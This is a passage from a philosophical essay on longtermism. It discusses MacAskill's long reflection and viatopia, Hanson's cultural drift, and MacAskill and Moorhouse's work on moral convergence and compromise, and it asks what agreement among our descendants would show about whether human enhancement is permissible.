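The EA Forum article reports another objection, that humanity couldn't become safe from extinction without first making large, irreversible decisions about space, global government and human enhancement. But the long reflection was supposed to answer those questions.

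MacAskill has since proposed more modest steps in Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*. The country leading in AI could pause development of its most advanced systems for one month, then decide whether it needed another. Or a convention could write a world constitution that lasted only a year. "Viatopia" is his word for a society that can guide itself towards a nearly ideal outcome, whatever that turns out to be. In *Better Futures* (2025), he describes the long reflection as only one possible version of viatopia, and says that committing today to a particular vision of the future would be a great mistake.

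Short extensions are easier to imagine than a pause of ten thousand years, and each could be based on the latest information. But MacAskill deliberately borrows the mechanism from lock-in escape velocity, and repeated extensions could again lead to lock-in. The officials who decided on each extension would also hold power during it. Unless outsiders could refuse an extension, it would be hard to tell whether the officials wanted to continue the reflection or to stay in power.

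### Waiting, drift and competition

Waiting also harms people in ordinary ways. If a country delays gene therapy for forty years to be sure about it, people with inherited diseases will die in the meantime. A million years may be a small fraction of humanity's future, but many generations would live their entire lives during a delay that long.

Values also change while people wait. Hanson has warned in recent years about what he calls cultural drift. In his account, the world once had many small cultures, and war, famine and disease eliminated those with damaging customs. Now a few large cultures increasingly resemble one another, change quickly and face much weaker selection, so their customs can move in damaging directions for a long time before anything corrects them. His main example is falling birth rates.

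If Hanson is right, a forecast that our descendants will accept enhancement may be evidence only of which way customs happen to be moving. However, he uses "damaging" to mean bad for a culture's survival. Stronger competition would correct drift that is damaging in that sense, but cultures can survive by being cruel, and a practice that helped a culture outgrow its neighbours could still be wrong. If enhancement spread because enhanced populations won wars, its success would not be evidence that it was permissible.

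MacAskill makes a similar point in passages that Hanson quotes. He denies that faster growth or higher fertility makes a society morally superior, and wants reason, reflection and empathy to determine which values spread. He suggests international rules to stop any country from becoming too populous. Hanson replies that deliberation has probably not changed values much so far, and that an authority strong enough to limit competition would be more likely to cause lock-in than to prevent it. He expects competition to make values converge too, but much more slowly.

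A central authority could make one mistake universal, while competition preserves variety only until somebody wins. We would learn the most from our descendants if they formed several societies that lived differently, could watch each other's results, and were not in danger of conquest. Nobody has shown how to keep such an arrangement stable for long.

### Whether free and informed people would agree

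Even if humanity avoids all these dangers, and our descendants are free, well informed and in no hurry, they might still disagree. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, asks whether they would reach "widespread, accurate, and motivational convergence", in which most people with power come to understand correctly what makes the future good and are significantly motivated to pursue it. They would have to want what is good, whatever it turned out to be. A woman who helps the poor because she thinks it best, but who would keep doing so even if she learned that something else was better, lacks this motivation.

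MacAskill and Moorhouse think convergence is unlikely even in "reasonably good conditions", meaning that nothing major would stop people from achieving a mostly great future if they wanted one. People already agree about a good deal, but largely about things like health and wealth, which are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks satisfying preferences matters both want to cure diseases. But with enough technology, the first might want to create lives of undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences, which the second might regard as worthless.

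Some agreement also results from pressure. In 1890, after a long campaign by the United States government against polygamy, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation that ended the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Moreover, people have done very little moral reflection so far, and those whose views are close today could disagree widely after reflecting much more.

Advice from superintelligent AI would probably correct factual mistakes and bad reasoning. But people with different values could ask for different kinds of advice, as politicians choose advisers who share their outlook. They might also ignore the advice. For example, a man buying his partner a birthday present may suspect that after countless years of ethical reflection he would spend the money on strangers, but he will probably still buy the present.

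The central argument in *Convergence and Compromise* is that there is reason to doubt people would converge on the same values, whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are such truths, they may well strike most people as strange or even alien. People who learned them might not act on them, and people who expected to find them motivating might prefer not to learn them. If there are no such truths, it is hard to see why people who start from different values would all come to share the same ones. Even two people who agreed that pleasure was the only good would still have to agree on which experiences were best and what kinds of brain could produce them most efficiently. They would also have to choose how to reflect, for example how much weight to give their first intuitions, and nothing would make one choice correct.

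MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe blockers, which could prevent reasonably good conditions from ever arising. Humanity could go extinct. Evolutionary forces could determine the future without anybody choosing it. False beliefs about non-moral matters could spread more easily than true ones, and some might be almost impossible to give up. An early lock-in could also leave the people who make the most important decisions unable to bring about a mostly great future. MacAskill and Moorhouse think there may be other blockers that nobody has thought of.

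They put more hope in compromise. If even a minority came to hold the right view and cared about it, they could bargain with everyone else. For example, one group might fill the Milky Way with the kind of society it wanted and leave the other galaxies to people with different ideals. Compromise requires a wide range of views to survive among people with power, so a concentration of power would endanger it.

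### How much agreement Douglas needs

These doubts are another reason to think that the non-corruption condition is not enough, and that we also need some reason to trust our descendants' starting assumptions. If two uncorrupted groups reached opposite verdicts because they started from different values, each verdict would mainly be evidence of that group's starting values.

But Douglas needs much less agreement than MacAskill and Moorhouse do. They ask whether people would agree closely enough to achieve at least half the value of the best feasible future, which they believe is a very narrow target. Douglas asks whether our descendants are more likely to accept a particular practice if it is right than if it is wrong. People who disagree about the ideal life can still be good judges of whether to permit a treatment for memory loss, because a good memory is useful in nearly every kind of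 life. We should expect them to be less reliable about a practice that changes what people enjoy or care about, where the philosophies of pleasure and preference give different answers. So the doubts about convergence weaken the argument for gene therapy only a little, the argument for enhancement more, and any argument for redesigning human desires a great deal.

The doubts about motivation apply to the inference from what our descendants choose to what they believe. They are another reason to rely on forecasts of what our descendants will think, and not just of what they will do.

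Disagreement among our descendants could be informative. In one of the interviews MichaelA collected, MacAskill said that if there is a correct moral view, he would hope that very well-informed people with a vast amount of time would converge on it. If they didn't, he would become more suspicious of the idea that there is one. By the same reasoning, agreement among people who started from different values would be good evidence for the view they reached. Suppose three societies with different traditions each have an 80 per cent chance of judging enhancement correctly, independently of one another. If one of them approves, the odds that enhancement is permissible should rise by a factor of 4. If all three approve, they should rise by a factor of 64. Global value lock-in would leave only one tradition to consult, even if the values that prevailed happened to be the right ones.
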